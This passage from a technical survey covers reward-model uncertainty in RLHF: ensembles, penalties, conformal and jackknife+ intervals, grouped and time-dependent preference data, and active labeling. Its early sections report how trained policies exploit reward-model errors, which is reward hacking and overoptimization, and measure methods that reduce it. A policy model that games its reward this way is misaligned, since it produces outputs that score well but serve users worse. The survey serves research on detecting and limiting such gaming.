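*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports both findings. It proves that if the reward models in an ensemble are correct on average, a policy trained on their mean approaches the best policy for the true reward as the ensemble grows. If the models share a bias, the policy instead approaches the best policy for the biased reward.

Afrin and Shihab calculate how much best-of-n selection can exploit the errors that remain after averaging. If these errors have variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the selected response is overrated by at most

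√(2v log n)

on average, apart from any constant error that affects every response to the prompt equally. With the variances from the earlier example of shared and individual errors, the limits for best-of-64 are 4.1 points with one member, 3.2 with five and 2.9 with a hundred. The first four extra members reduce the limit by about a fifth, but the next 95 reduce it by less than a tenth.

They also compared the rules on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five learned judges scored them. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the 120 test problems. The minimum and the uncertainty penalty each selected a correct answer for 13 problems, the mean for 12, and the best single judge for 9. The one-problem difference between the mean and the conservative rules is too small to favor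 either. The five-member mean selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average. The model that wrote the answers is far smaller than current ones, so the test provides little evidence about how a stronger policy would exploit the same judges.

Other forms of caution may even make exploitation worse. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained more conservatively on fixed data exploited the reward more when training continued on new responses. That caution came from the setting β in the earlier training, not from penalizing disagreement. In the later stage, the policy trained on an ensemble's mean and quickly found responses that some members scored too highly but others did not. Such exploits create a wide spread in the scores, so a disagreement penalty could at least detect them.

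### Cheaper ways to measure the uncertainty

A full ensemble requires keeping several complete reward models in memory during policy training. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used less memory by putting three linear heads on one shared network and taking the lowest of their three scores. They trained the network along with the heads. The reward model and the policy had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. With PPO, the gold score rose and then fell under a single reward model, while the three heads did about as well as an ensemble of three separate models.

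Another option is to train a single model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each response. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) extends the Bradley–Terry model in this way and subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward. The policy improved for more training steps than with an ordinary reward model, but its performance still eventually declined. In *PRISM* (unrelated to the data set of the same name), Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) combine several normal distributions to represent conflicting preferences. They use the predicted variances to limit the influence of unreliable rewards, and report less reward hacking.

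### Asking a stronger judge instead

A penalty lowers an uncertain score whether or not the score was wrong. The routing method of Xu and colleagues instead sends uncertain pairs to a stronger judge, which in their experiments is the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Because the method measures uncertainty by distance from the training data, it can flag an unfamiliar response even when all the members of an ensemble would agree on its score, provided that the reward model's internal representation of the response is far from those of the training data.

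On RM-Bench, a test with many pairs in which the worse response has the more appealing style, the reward model alone was right on 68.0% of pairs and DeepSeek-R1 on 88.1%. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 81.9%, closing 69% of the gap between the two models. Sending the same number of random pairs raised it to 77.1%, closing 45% of the gap.

DeepSeek-R1 also took longer to judge the uncertain pairs, so comparing by number of calls slightly overstates the benefit of routing by uncertainty. But it was still more accurate than random routing for about the same running time on RewardBench, reaching 90.6% in 540 seconds compared with 89.1% in 541 seconds.

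Xu and colleagues then used the combined judgments to train a policy with reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the policy wrote four responses, and each response's reward depended on how it compared with the other three. Without DeepSeek-R1, the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, was 28.1%. When DeepSeek-R1 judged about 18% of the pairs, the win rate was 28.5% if those pairs were chosen at random and 29.8% if they were chosen for their uncertainty. These gains are much smaller than the gains in accuracy and are reported without error bars. Routing also can't correct DeepSeek-R1's own mistakes.

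### Why a better policy is weak evidence for accurate intervals

A penalty can improve a policy even if the uncertainty estimate behind it is badly calibrated. Suppose an ensemble's variance is always one-tenth of the true error variance. A developer who tunes the penalty weight λ for the best policy will choose a value ten times as large as with the correct variance and get the same policy. But if the errors are normally distributed, the ensemble's "90%" intervals will contain the true reward only about 40% of the time. Hahami and colleagues also suggest that tuning λ may compensate for poor calibration.

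Coste and colleagues' results show that a policy's performance is weak evidence that the uncertainty estimates have the right scale. If many values of λ work about equally well, so would uncertainties that are several times too large or too small. Ahmed and colleagues describe the minimum of their three heads as "technically miscalibrated", even though using it reduced overoptimization. The gains from using the mean are even weaker evidence of calibration, because the mean ignores the spread of the scores.

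A penalty might also work for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. Subtracting a point for every hundred words would discourage padded answers, although length doesn't measure the reward model's uncertainty. Conversely, accurate coverage doesn't guarantee a better policy. Even if jackknife intervals cover exactly 90% of true ratings, subtracting their constant margin from each score leaves every best-of-n choice unchanged.

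Comparisons with a random control, like the one Xu and colleagues made, are more informative. Both versions sent the same number of pairs to the same judge, so the difference in accuracy must come from which pairs they sent. This is good evidence that the uncertainty estimate ranks pairs usefully, but it doesn't test whether the estimate has the right scale.

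## What happens when many comparisons share a prompt, a response or an annotator?

When comparisons share a prompt, leave-one-out errors are too small, so the intervals are too narrow for new prompts. If a developer leaves out one comparison but keeps others from the same prompt, the model is still trained on that prompt. Its errors are usually larger on a new user's prompt, which it wasn't trained on. The developer can fix this by leaving out all comparisons that share the prompt. The number of prompts then limits how precise the interval can be, however many comparisons each prompt has.

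### A counterexample with four ratings

Suppose a developer has four ratings, two for each of two responses. Judges gave the first response a 3 both times and the second an 8 both times. The model gives any response the rating of the most similar response in its training data.

If the developer leaves out one copy, the other remains, so the model predicts the rating exactly and all four leave-one-out residuals are zero. The four models also make the same prediction for a new response, because deleting one copy removes no information. If that prediction is 8, the 80% jackknife+ interval contains only 8 and misses any other true rating. For exchangeable data, its coverage would be at least 60%. The jackknife and minmax intervals also contain only 8. The intervals collapse to a single value in this way for any number of duplicated responses if the model reproduces its training ratings and ignores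 extra copies.

Correlation alone doesn't cause this failure. Suppose the developer has six ratings of three duplicated responses, shuffles them, and uses the last one as the test point. These data are just as correlated, but they are exchangeable. The test response always has a copy among the five training points, so the model predicts its rating exactly and the interval contains it. In the first case, the data aren't exchangeable because every training response has a copy and the new response doesn't.

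Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, limit how much coverage such a difference can cost. Let Z be the full data, including the test point, and let Zⁱ be the same data after swapping the test point with training point i. The loss of coverage is at most

(1/(n + 1)) · Σᵢ d_TV(Z, Zⁱ),

where d_TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For exchangeable data, every distance is 0. In the example with four ratings, each swap puts the response without a copy into the training data, which anyone could notice. Every distance is therefore 1, and the bound is 4/5, which leaves no guarantee at all.

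### Thirty-six comparisons from one ranking

Preference data contain many partial duplicates of this kind. When an InstructGPT labeler ranks nine responses, the ranking yields 36 comparisons, and each response appears in eight of them. If a developer leaves out the comparison between the first and third responses, the remaining data still imply its result, because the first beat the second and the second beat the third. The same is true of every comparison except the eight between neighbors in the ranking. A model that memorizes the ranking could therefore predict any of the other 28 correctly without learning anything that applies to a new prompt.

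*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the InstructGPT reward model overfit in a single pass when all the comparisons were shuffled together. Processing all the comparisons from a prompt at once fixed this and improved accuracy on validation data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this as the usual practice and notes that it also stops prompts with more responses from dominating the training loss. But processing comparisons by prompt doesn't fix the leave-one-out intervals, because a model trained without one comparison would still train on as many as 35 others from the same prompt.

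Shared users, similar prompts and shared annotators cause the same problem. The InstructGPT team put all of each user's prompts in just one of the training, validation and test sets, used at most 200 prompts per user, and removed prompts that began with the same long passage. That last step would not catch paraphrases such as "Write a haiku about autumn" and "Could you write me a haiku about autumn?"

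To measure the effect of sharing annotators, the team also divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by labelers in the held-out group. This difference is small, but all the labelers came from one screened pool, and the general public might differ from them more.

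### How much information correlated comparisons carry

Suppose each prompt has m comparisons, and any two comparisons from the same prompt have correlation ρ. The variance of an average over all n comparisons is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent comparisons. The average is therefore as precise as one based on

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent comparisons, a number known as the effective sample size.

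Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts with 36 comparisons each, and comparisons that share a prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The effective sample size is then 36,000/11.5, or about 3,130 independent comparisons. If a reward model agrees with judges on 70% of the comparisons, the standard error of that figure is about 0.8 percentage points, while a formula that assumes independence gives 0.24 points.

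Ranking more responses per prompt adds little. With four responses per prompt, the same 1,000 prompts give 6,000 comparisons, equivalent to 2,400 independent ones. Adding comparisons per prompt can't raise the effective sample size above 1,000/0.3, or about 3,333, whereas doubling the number of prompts doubles it. These figures apply to averages. The correlations affect network training and quantile estimation differently.

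Even a weak correlation between an annotator's judgments can greatly reduce the effective sample size when that annotator judges many prompts. InstructGPT's reward data had about 33,000 training prompts, and the project had about 40 labelers, an average of roughly 825 prompts per labeler. If judgments by the same labeler had a correlation of 0.05, one comparison from each prompt would give an effective sample size of about 780. With the same correlation, the 42,306 comparisons that Liu, Lu and Sun took from PRISM, about 28 per person, would give an effective sample size of about 17,900.

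### Leaving out whole prompts

The jackknife+ needs only a small change for grouped data. For each prompt, the developer trains a model without any of that prompt's data and uses it to calculate residuals for all the prompt's responses. In the example with four ratings, leaving out both copies of a response raises the residual from 0 to 5. The 80% interval also becomes infinitely wide, because a finite one requires at least four distinct responses and the example has only two.

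Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, prove that this leave-one-group-out jackknife+ interval covers the rating of a response to a new prompt with probability at least 1 − 2α. They assume hierarchical exchangeability, meaning that the prompts are exchangeable with one another and so are the responses within each prompt. The training algorithm may use the grouping of responses by prompt, for example by processing each prompt's data as one unit, provided that the order of the prompts doesn't matter.

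This method requires one model per prompt. Leaving out whole folds of prompts would require fewer models. Lee and colleagues note that their approach extends to a method closely related to CV+, but they don't work out the details.

Ensembles need a similar change, which is to drop whole prompts instead of individual comparisons. If each member drops about half of the comparisons at random, as in Gleave and Irving's experiment, the chance that it keeps none of a prompt's 36 comparisons is one in 2³⁶, or about one in 69 billion. Every member then trains on essentially every prompt, so their disagreement is a poor measure of how the scores would change with a different set of prompts.

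Leaving out whole prompts is appropriate only if the model will be used on new ones. If thousands of students submit the same homework question, many future prompts will closely match the training data, and leaving out whole prompts will make the intervals wider than necessary. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, treat prediction for a new group and prediction for a known group as separate tasks. If each prompt is a group, a developer can calibrate on a known prompt's ratings alone, but a 90% interval then requires about ten ratings for that prompt.

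### Calibrating on groups

For split conformal prediction, the developer should also assign whole prompts to either training or calibration. This keeps the calibration errors realistic, but errors on the same prompt or from the same annotator are still correlated.

Suppose the calibration data contain 1,000 ratings from each of five annotators, and the model's error is the same size on every rating by a given annotator but differs between annotators, because some are consistently stricter than others. The 90th percentile of the 5,000 errors is then the error for the annotator the model predicts worst. A new annotator's error is equally likely to take any of the six places in the ranking, so an interval based on that percentile covers it with probability 5/6, or 83%, instead of the intended 90%. Collecting more ratings from each of the same five annotators would not change this.

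Dunn and colleagues solve the problem by drawing one observation at random from each group. These observations are exchangeable with one from a new group, so coverage is at least 1 − α. But the result depends heavily on the draw. In a simulation with 100 groups of 100 observations, repeated draws from the same data put the upper end of a 90% interval between 1.6 and 3.6. Combining 100 draws each time kept it between 2.4 and 2.7. Dunn and colleagues proved coverage of only 1 − 2α for the combined version, and Lee and colleagues later raised this guarantee to 1 − α when the calibration data are separate from the training data.

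Lee and colleagues' own method, hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP), uses every calibration observation. With K calibration prompts, each prompt gets a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its responses, so a prompt with nine responses counts as much as one with four. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an imaginary infinite error, which stands for the new prompt. The margin is the smallest value such that errors at or below it have a total weight of at least 1 − α.

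Coverage is at least 1 − α and, if errors from different prompts never tie, at most 1 − α + 2/(K + 1). Besides α, these limits depend only on K, the number of prompts. In the example with five annotators, the infinite error has weight 1/6, which is more than 10%, so HCP returns an infinite margin instead of one that is too small. A finite 90% interval requires at least nine groups.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with a coverage target of 80%, using half of the groups for calibration. The pooled method in the table also gives every group equal weight, but it leaves out the infinite error.

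| Method | 20 groups of 2: coverage, average width | 100 groups of 5: coverage, average width |
|---|---|---|
| HCP | 85.5%, 5.42 | 81.3%, 3.84 |
| One draw per group | 81.8%, 4.82 | 80.5%, 3.85 |
| Pooled | 76.6%, 4.36 | 79.5%, 3.69 |

With few groups, HCP covers more than its target and the pooled method covers less. The differences nearly disappear with 50 calibration groups.

These figures are averages over many calibration sets, but a developer has only one. If the developer draws once from each group, the earlier bound on the miss rate of split conformal prediction applies, with the number of groups as the sample size. With 40 annotators, the developer can be 99% confident only that a 90% interval misses at most 34% of the time, however many ratings each annotator provides.

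### Coverage within each prompt

Even with 90% coverage overall, the misses could all fall on the same tenth of new prompts. In best-of-64 selection, all 64 intervals for each of those prompts would then be wrong.

Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, offer a stronger guarantee. They leave out each group in turn and find the margin that would cover a share 1 − α of its observations. They then take a high quantile of these margins across groups and extend the range of the leave-one-group-out predictions by this quantile at both ends, as in the minmax interval. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting intervals contain at least a share 1 − α of a new group's observations. The observations within a group don't have to be exchangeable.

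This takes more data per prompt. A prompt needs nine rated responses to give a finite margin for a share of 90%, and four for a share of 80%. In experiments with chemical sensors and species classification, leaving out one group at a time tended to give smaller sets than a single split when there were few groups, but the single split did better when there were many.

If several people rate the same response, a developer can also limit how unevenly the misses are spread across responses. Let a(x) be the probability that the interval for response x misses a new rating. Two independent ratings of x both fall outside the interval with probability a(x)². A variant of HCP by Lee and colleagues takes the smaller error from each pair of ratings of the same response, and sets the margin so that a new pair's smaller error exceeds it with probability at most α². The average of a(x)² is then at most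 α². At the 90% level (α = 0.1), at most 4% of responses can therefore have a miss rate of 50% or more, compared with 20% under marginal coverage alone.

How much the stronger guarantee widens the intervals depends on how well their width follows the noise. In a simulation with an 80% coverage target and very uneven noise, constant-width intervals had to widen until they missed only 10% of ratings on average. When the width followed an estimate of the noise, the intervals missed 19% on average, close to the 20% the target allows, so the stronger guarantee required almost no extra width.

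### When comparisons overlap by prompt and by annotator

If each prompt goes to only one annotator, leaving out an annotator's data also removes all the comparisons for that person's prompts, so grouping by annotator accounts for both shared prompts and shared annotators. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) usually collected one label per comparison, but this doesn't ensure one annotator per prompt, because different comparisons for the same prompt can go to different people.

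If several annotators judge each prompt, the developer has to decide whether the interval should cover new annotators as well as new prompts. If the same pool of annotators will set the standard for future prompts, it is enough to leave out prompts. If the interval should cover a new person's judgment of a new prompt, each calibration error has to come from a model trained without any judgments by that annotator or on that prompt. Dividing both the prompts and the annotators into five groups gives 25 blocks of judgments. For each block, the developer trains a model on the judgments that share none of its prompts or annotators. If the judgments are spread evenly, this is 4/5 × 4/5, or 64% of the data.

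The errors are then realistic, but they still overlap in both ways. A two-way version of Dunn and colleagues' single draw gives a guarantee. The developer holds some prompts and annotators out of training, assigns each held-out annotator a different held-out prompt, and calibrates only on the resulting judgments. If the prompts are exchangeable, the annotators are exchangeable, and the pairing doesn't depend on the judgments, then these judgments are exchangeable with a new annotator's judgment of a new prompt. The number of annotators will probably limit the size of the calibration set. Holding out 20% of InstructGPT's 40 labelers would provide only eight calibration points, one too few for a finite 90% interval.

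A developer might instead give more weight to annotators who resemble the new one in age or education. Tu and Giesecke (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, study a similar approach for data that follow several units, such as stocks, over time. They prove that one can't tell from the observed data how well the similar units match the target. Without assumptions linking the units or the dates, two scenarios can produce identical data up to the target's next outcome, but their method never misses in one and misses half the time in the other. Weighting annotators by resemblance would likewise rest on an assumption that the developer can't confirm from their past ratings.

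### Leaving out a window of time

Data collected around the same time can also be similar. For example, users may send similar prompts for several days after a news event. When a developer leaves out a prompt from the middle of that period, the model can learn from similar prompts sent before and after it, whereas a model in use has only the earlier ones.

*Leave a Window Out* (Jiang, Barber and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by leaving out each training point together with the τ points that follow it. It keeps the earlier points because they would also be available in real use. As in the jackknife, the interval is centered on the prediction of a model trained on all the data.

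They illustrate the problem with a series in which each item is the sum of two random vectors, one shared with the item before and one with the item after. The task is to predict the next item by averaging what followed the two most similar past items. When the vectors have many dimensions, the items most similar to each item are its neighbors in time. A left-out item in the middle has a neighbor on each side and a mean squared error of about 1 per dimension, while the newest item has only one neighbor and an error of about 2, so the jackknife sets its margin from errors that are too small. Also leaving out the items that come after the left-out one removes its second neighbor and raises the error to about 2.

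For a series like this one, Jiang and colleagues prove that coverage is at least

1 − α − 2√ν − (τ + 1)/n

if τ is long enough to span the dependence and the model is stable. Stability here means that leaving out a random block of τ + 1 points changes the error on the test point by more than a small amount t with probability at most ν, and the interval has to be wider by t at each end. In the earlier five-neighbor model with 60,000 ratings, τ = 5 gives t = 0 and ν = 0.0005, so a 90% interval would have guaranteed coverage of about 85.5%. For other series, the guarantee weakens further if points more than τ apart still depend on each other.

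In a test on a 50-dimensional version of the series with 200 points and τ = 5, the method's coverage was close to 90% for all five prediction algorithms, including ridge regression and a small neural network. The jackknife's coverage was too low for several of them, while split conformal prediction covered about 90% but gave much larger regions. These results are better than the theory guarantees. For the ten-neighbor model in this test, ν is 0.3, which makes the bound negative.

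The method also worked on hourly traffic readings and solar power measurements, with τ = 20. The jackknife did worst on the solar data with the ten-neighbor model, where its coverage was well below 90%. Leaving out windows brought coverage back close to the target. None of these tests involved a reward model. The guarantees for general time series also assume that the process generating the data stays the same over time, which is doubtful if earlier models helped choose which responses to label.

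## What happens when earlier models chose which data to label?

If an earlier model influenced which responses people rated, the jackknife+ loses its coverage guarantee. The chosen responses aren't typical, so the model's errors on them can be larger or smaller than on ordinary responses. Leaving out a rating also doesn't undo its effect on what the developer collected next. Statisticians have corrections for this, but they require limited drift, a fully recorded selection rule or a correct model of the reward. Setting aside some randomly chosen ratings is usually simpler.

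### How models end up choosing their own data

In active selection, a model picks the comparisons that people label. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, fit a linear reward model to the labels collected so far, then request a label for the prompt and pair of responses with the largest value of

√(zᵀH⁻¹z),

where z is the difference between the two responses' features. This is the square root of the Laplace variance for a linear head. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, instead take prompts as they arrive and request a label only if a similar measure exceeds a threshold. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists many other methods, some of them based on D-optimal design, which chooses data to make a linear model's confidence region as small as possible.

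Das and colleagues prove that random selection can do badly. Their example has two features, and for every prompt except one, the responses differ only in the first feature. With a million prompts and 10,000 random labels, the trained model picks the worse response to the exceptional prompt with probability at least 98%. Active selection would request a label for that prompt in the first or second round. But this result concerns the worst loss on any prompt, and a mistake on one prompt in a million barely affects average quality. In their experiments with two small language models, active selection beat random selection, whereas Gleave and Irving found no significant benefit from active selection.

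Models also influence the data when developers collect comparisons in rounds. People compare the current policy's responses, the developer uses the results to train a new reward model and policy, and the new policy generates the next responses. Anthropic collected comparisons this way for its 2022 assistant, as did Meta for Llama 2. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same loop and notes that most earlier work built its questions from the learning system's recorded behavior. Even if the developer picks prompts at random, earlier labels affect the policy and therefore the responses that people judge next.

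### Errors on chosen responses can mislead in either direction

Suppose an active learner requests ratings for the responses it is least sure about, and its errors on them have a standard deviation of 2 points, compared with 1 point on ordinary responses. If the errors are normally distributed, a 90% margin based on the chosen responses is 3.3 points. This margin covers 99.9% of ordinary responses, but the intervals are twice as wide as they need to be for 90% coverage.

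The opposite can happen because the early model's uncertainty often disappears once the ratings arrive. Suppose an early model has seen few short factual answers, so it selects thousands of them for labeling. Judges agree closely about such answers, and the final model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Most users ask for essays, where the standard deviation is 1 point. The 90% margin calculated from the factual answers is 0.82 points, which covers the errors on only 59% of essays.

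Barber and colleagues make a similar point about data that change over time. Coverage is too low if the noise is growing and too high if it is shrinking, and nobody can tell which to expect without further assumptions.

### Deleting a rating leaves its consequences in place

Suppose a reward model predicts 7 for a haiku and a judge gives it 2. This error makes the model uncertain about poems, so the selection rule picks 40 more for rating. To build a jackknife+ interval, the developer later retrains the model without the haiku but with the other 40 poems. The retrained model predicts 2.3 for the haiku, so the residual is 0.3. But without the haiku's rating, the developer wouldn't have collected those 40 ratings, and the model would have predicted 7, an error of 5.

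The jackknife+ guarantee assumes that the haiku and a new response are exchangeable. But the haiku's rating led to 40 similar ones, while the new response hasn't been rated and so can't have led to any. If the new response is of an unfamiliar kind, the model's error on it is more likely to be close to 5 than to 0.3.

Influence functions and the jackknife standard error have the same problem, because they also take the remaining data as given. To find out what would have happened without the haiku, the developer would have to repeat the collection from that point and get ratings for responses that nobody has judged. An AI judge could supply those ratings, but the developer would have to repeat the process for every deletion.

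The developer does have one realistic error for each rating, the error of the model in use just before that rating arrived. For the haiku, this error is 5. But the early models trained on less data than the final one, so their errors tend to be too large, and the errors still come from the responses chosen for labeling.

### Fixed weights for gradual change

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber and colleagues adapt the jackknife+ by giving each training point a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. A point gets a higher weight if the developer expects it to resemble the new one. The normalized weights are

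w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ),

and the remaining share, 1/(1 + w₁ + … + wₙ), goes to an infinite error. The interval runs from the weighted α quantile of μ̂₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ to the weighted 1 − α quantile of μ̂₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ. Its coverage is at least

1 − 2α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · d_TV(Z, Zⁱ),

where Zⁱ is again the data after swapping the new point with training point i.

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 ratings a week for ten weeks. The distribution shifts by a total variation distance of 0.02 each week, and new responses come from the same distribution as those in week ten. If the ratings are independent, each one lowers the coverage guarantee by at most its normalized weight times 2d − d², where d is the distance between its distribution and that of the new responses. With equal weights, the guarantee for a 90% jackknife+ interval falls from 80% to about 63%. If each week's ratings instead get half the weight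 of the following week's, the guarantee is about 76%.

Barber and colleagues tested weighting with full conformal prediction on 2,000 simulated points, with true coefficients that changed gradually. Weighting each point 1% less than the one after it raised average coverage from 83.8% to 88.8%, against a 90% target. The same weighting raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0% on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. No model influenced which data came next in either test.

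When earlier models influence which data are labeled, the ratings aren't independent and the distances can be much larger. If we swap the haiku with a new essay, the data contain a burst of requests for poems just after an unremarkable essay, which would rarely happen in a real history, so the distance is close to 1. Barber and colleagues prove a tighter bound that compares only the residuals before and after the swap, but the developer can't calculate those distances from a single history.

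The developer also has to choose the weights without looking at the data. Weights based on the week of collection meet this condition, but weights based on an earlier model's uncertainty do not, because that uncertainty depended on earlier ratings. If the weights do depend on the data, the bound has to use distances that are conditional on the weights.

Developers often train on the rounds in order, which violates the symmetry that the ordinary jackknife+ requires. The weighted method does help with this problem. Barber and colleagues restore the guarantee by picking one point at random, using the normalized weights as probabilities, and training every leave-one-out model as if that point had arrived last.

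### Exact weights from the selection rule

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, calculate the weights from the way the data arose. Suppose we know all n + 1 data points, including the new one, but not the order in which they arrived. The weight of point i is the probability that it came last:

Σ_{σ: σ(n+1)=i} f(z_σ(1), …, z_σ(n+1)) / Σ_σ f(z_σ(1), …, z_σ(n+1)).

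Here f is the joint density of the data. The denominator sums over every order σ, and the numerator sums over only the orders that end with i. If the data are exchangeable, every order has the same density, so each weight is 1/(n + 1). A conformal interval with these weights has coverage of at least 1 − α for any joint density f, as long as the developer knows f.

Most of f cancels if the ratings a given response would receive don't depend on when or why the developer chose it, leaving only the selection probabilities. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) studies the single-step case, in which a model trained on the data determines the distribution of the next input. Prinster and colleagues extend this to any number of steps.

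Suppose a developer has 99 rated responses, drawn at random from a large pool and used only for calibration. Nine are unusual and have the nine largest errors. A model trained on other data selects the next response to label. It is ten times as likely to pick any given unusual response as any given plain one, and it picks an unusual one. Each plain response therefore gets a weight of 1 and each unusual one a weight of 10, for a total of 90 + 90 + 10 = 190. The new response's share of that total, 10/190 or 5.3%, is assigned to an infinite error.

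Ordinary split conformal prediction would set a 90% margin at the 90th smallest error, below the errors of all nine unusual responses. With the weights, the margin has to be the largest of the 99 errors, because the errors below it have only 89.5% of the total weight.

#### The cost of several steps

After several steps, the calculation also has to consider which point came second to last, third to last and so on. If the selection model doesn't depend on the order of its training data, the two most recent steps give

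weight of i ∝ p(xᵢ | all points but i) · Σ_{j≠i} p(xⱼ | all points but i and j),

where p is the probability that the rule selects a given input. Each earlier step adds another sum inside the last one. With 16 initial points and ten selected ones, the exact calculation has about 19 trillion terms.

Prinster and colleagues therefore use only the last few steps, which makes the guarantee approximate. In their timing test, which started with 16 calibration points, calculating the weights took 1.6 milliseconds for three steps and 14 seconds for six. Each step after the third multiplied the time by about 20.

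#### What the developer has to record

The formula requires selection probabilities for hypothetical histories in which some points are missing. If those points helped train the selection model, the developer has to retrain it without them. Retraining doesn't require new ratings, because the formula uses only inputs that people have already rated. Split conformal prediction avoids the retraining by keeping calibration points out of the selection model's training data. The developer still has to save the selection model, the candidates and the exact selection rule at every step.

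The rule for choosing comparisons also has to involve chance. Das and colleagues always choose the most uncertain comparison, so the recorded order may be the only one their rule could have produced. If so, the new point gets all the weight and the interval is infinitely wide.

In repeated rounds, the randomness comes from the policy, and the developer can calculate the probability that the policy would write any given response. But these probabilities change enormously between rounds. If a new policy makes each of a response's 300 tokens 5% more probable, the whole response becomes about two million times as probable. A few responses could then receive almost all the weight.

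#### Coverage after active selection

Prinster and colleagues measured coverage during active learning on four standard data sets about aircraft noise, crime, medical spending and blog comments. They started with 64 training points and 16 calibration points, then used a Gaussian process, a model that gives a variance with each prediction, to select 70 more. The probability of selecting a point was proportional to exp(10u), where u was the model's variance at that point. They assigned each new point to the training set or the calibration set by coin flip.

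Three-step weights kept average coverage at or above the 90% target on all four data sets. Ordinary split conformal prediction, one-step weights, and a method that adjusts its intervals after each hit or miss fell below the target.

These figures describe coverage on the points the model selected. The team held out 250 random points from each data set but used them only to track the model's accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the intervals covered ordinary inputs. In principle, the developer can cover an ordinary input by using that input's own probability for the last step of the formula. The models here were also far smaller than a language reward model.

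Some of the intervals were infinitely wide, which happens when the new point's own weight exceeds 10%. The team fixed this by limiting how strongly the rule could favor any one candidate. Coverage stayed on target for all 70 steps, although accuracy sometimes improved more slowly at first.

The experiments used split conformal prediction. Prinster and colleagues also apply their theory to full conformal prediction, including a version with leave-one-out errors. They mention earlier work that extended methods in the jackknife+ family to a single step of selection.

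### Confidence bounds that allow adaptive choice

If a linear reward model is correct, its parameters can have valid confidence bounds no matter how the developer chose the comparisons. The usual proof relies on martingales, which are running totals whose next change averages zero, whatever has happened so far.

Suppose 70% of judges prefer response A to response B. If we code a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as 0, then subtract the true probability, 0.7, the result is 0.3 with probability 70% and −0.7 with probability 30%, so its average is zero. This is true even if a model chose the pair based on every earlier label, because the choice couldn't depend on the new one. The running sum of these differences is therefore a martingale, and standard bounds limit how far it is likely to move from zero.

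This argument doesn't apply to leave-one-out methods, because they set aside a label but keep the data that came after it, and those data contain information about the missing label. In the haiku example, the 40 requests for poems suggest that the first rating was a surprise.

Das and colleagues prove a bound for comparisons chosen by their algorithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate θ̂ after about t comparisons satisfies

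√((θ̂ − θ\*)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ\*)) ≤ C · S^(3/2) · √(d log(St/d) + log(t/δ)),

where θ\* is the true parameter vector, d is the number of features, S is an upper limit on the length of θ\*, and C is a constant. Each response's feature vector has length at most 1. For any pair of responses, the error in the estimated reward difference is then at most the right-hand side times √(zᵀH⁻¹z). The bound holds for all pairs at once, so it doesn't matter which pair the model selects next.

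Allowing for data chosen by earlier models makes the interval wider. With 60,000 comparisons, 4,096 features, δ = 0.1, and S and C set to 1, the right-hand side is about 105. This number multiplies √(zᵀH⁻¹z), which an ordinary 90% interval would multiply by 1.64. For an average comparison, √(zᵀH⁻¹z) is roughly 0.5, so the margin is more than 50 points. The assumptions already limit every reward difference to 2 points, so the interval adds no information. With only ten features, the margin would be about 0.26. The large multiplier doesn't affect which comparisons are chosen, because that depends only on which pair has the largest √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

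Ji and colleagues give a similar bound that divides by the smallest slope of the function that turns reward differences into probabilities. If the differences can reach 4 points, this slope is 0.018 under Bradley–Terry, which multiplies the bound by 57. Das and colleagues avoid much of this increase by including each comparison's own slope in H.

These bounds can fail if the reward isn't linear in the features. Suppose true quality rises with length up to 300 words and then falls. A linear model trained mostly on short answers learns that longer is better, while one trained mostly on long answers learns the opposite. The selection rule then affects which wrong relationship the model learns, and neither bound accounts for that error.

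The practical version of Ji and colleagues' method also departs from the theory. It modifies DPO to use the model's own prediction as the label when the model is confident. It needed about half as many human labels as ordinary DPO and did slightly better on a set of benchmarks. But the error in a predicted label doesn't average to zero, so the martingale argument doesn't apply to it. Leave-one-out residuals on such labels would measure agreement with an earlier version of the model, which could make the intervals much too narrow.

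### What a labeling project can know

A developer can easily record the date of each rating, the model that wrote the response, the available candidates and the selection scores. If the selection rule includes a random draw, the developer can record its probabilities too. Other influences on the data have no known probability. For example, annotators may skip difficult tasks, or a manager may request more coding prompts after a disappointing evaluation. In such cases, the weights from Prinster and colleagues can only be approximate.

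Both the exact weights and the linear bounds also assume that judges' standards stay the same. If new instructions tell annotators to mark down padding, a padded response will get a lower rating than before, and recording the selection rule doesn't correct for that.

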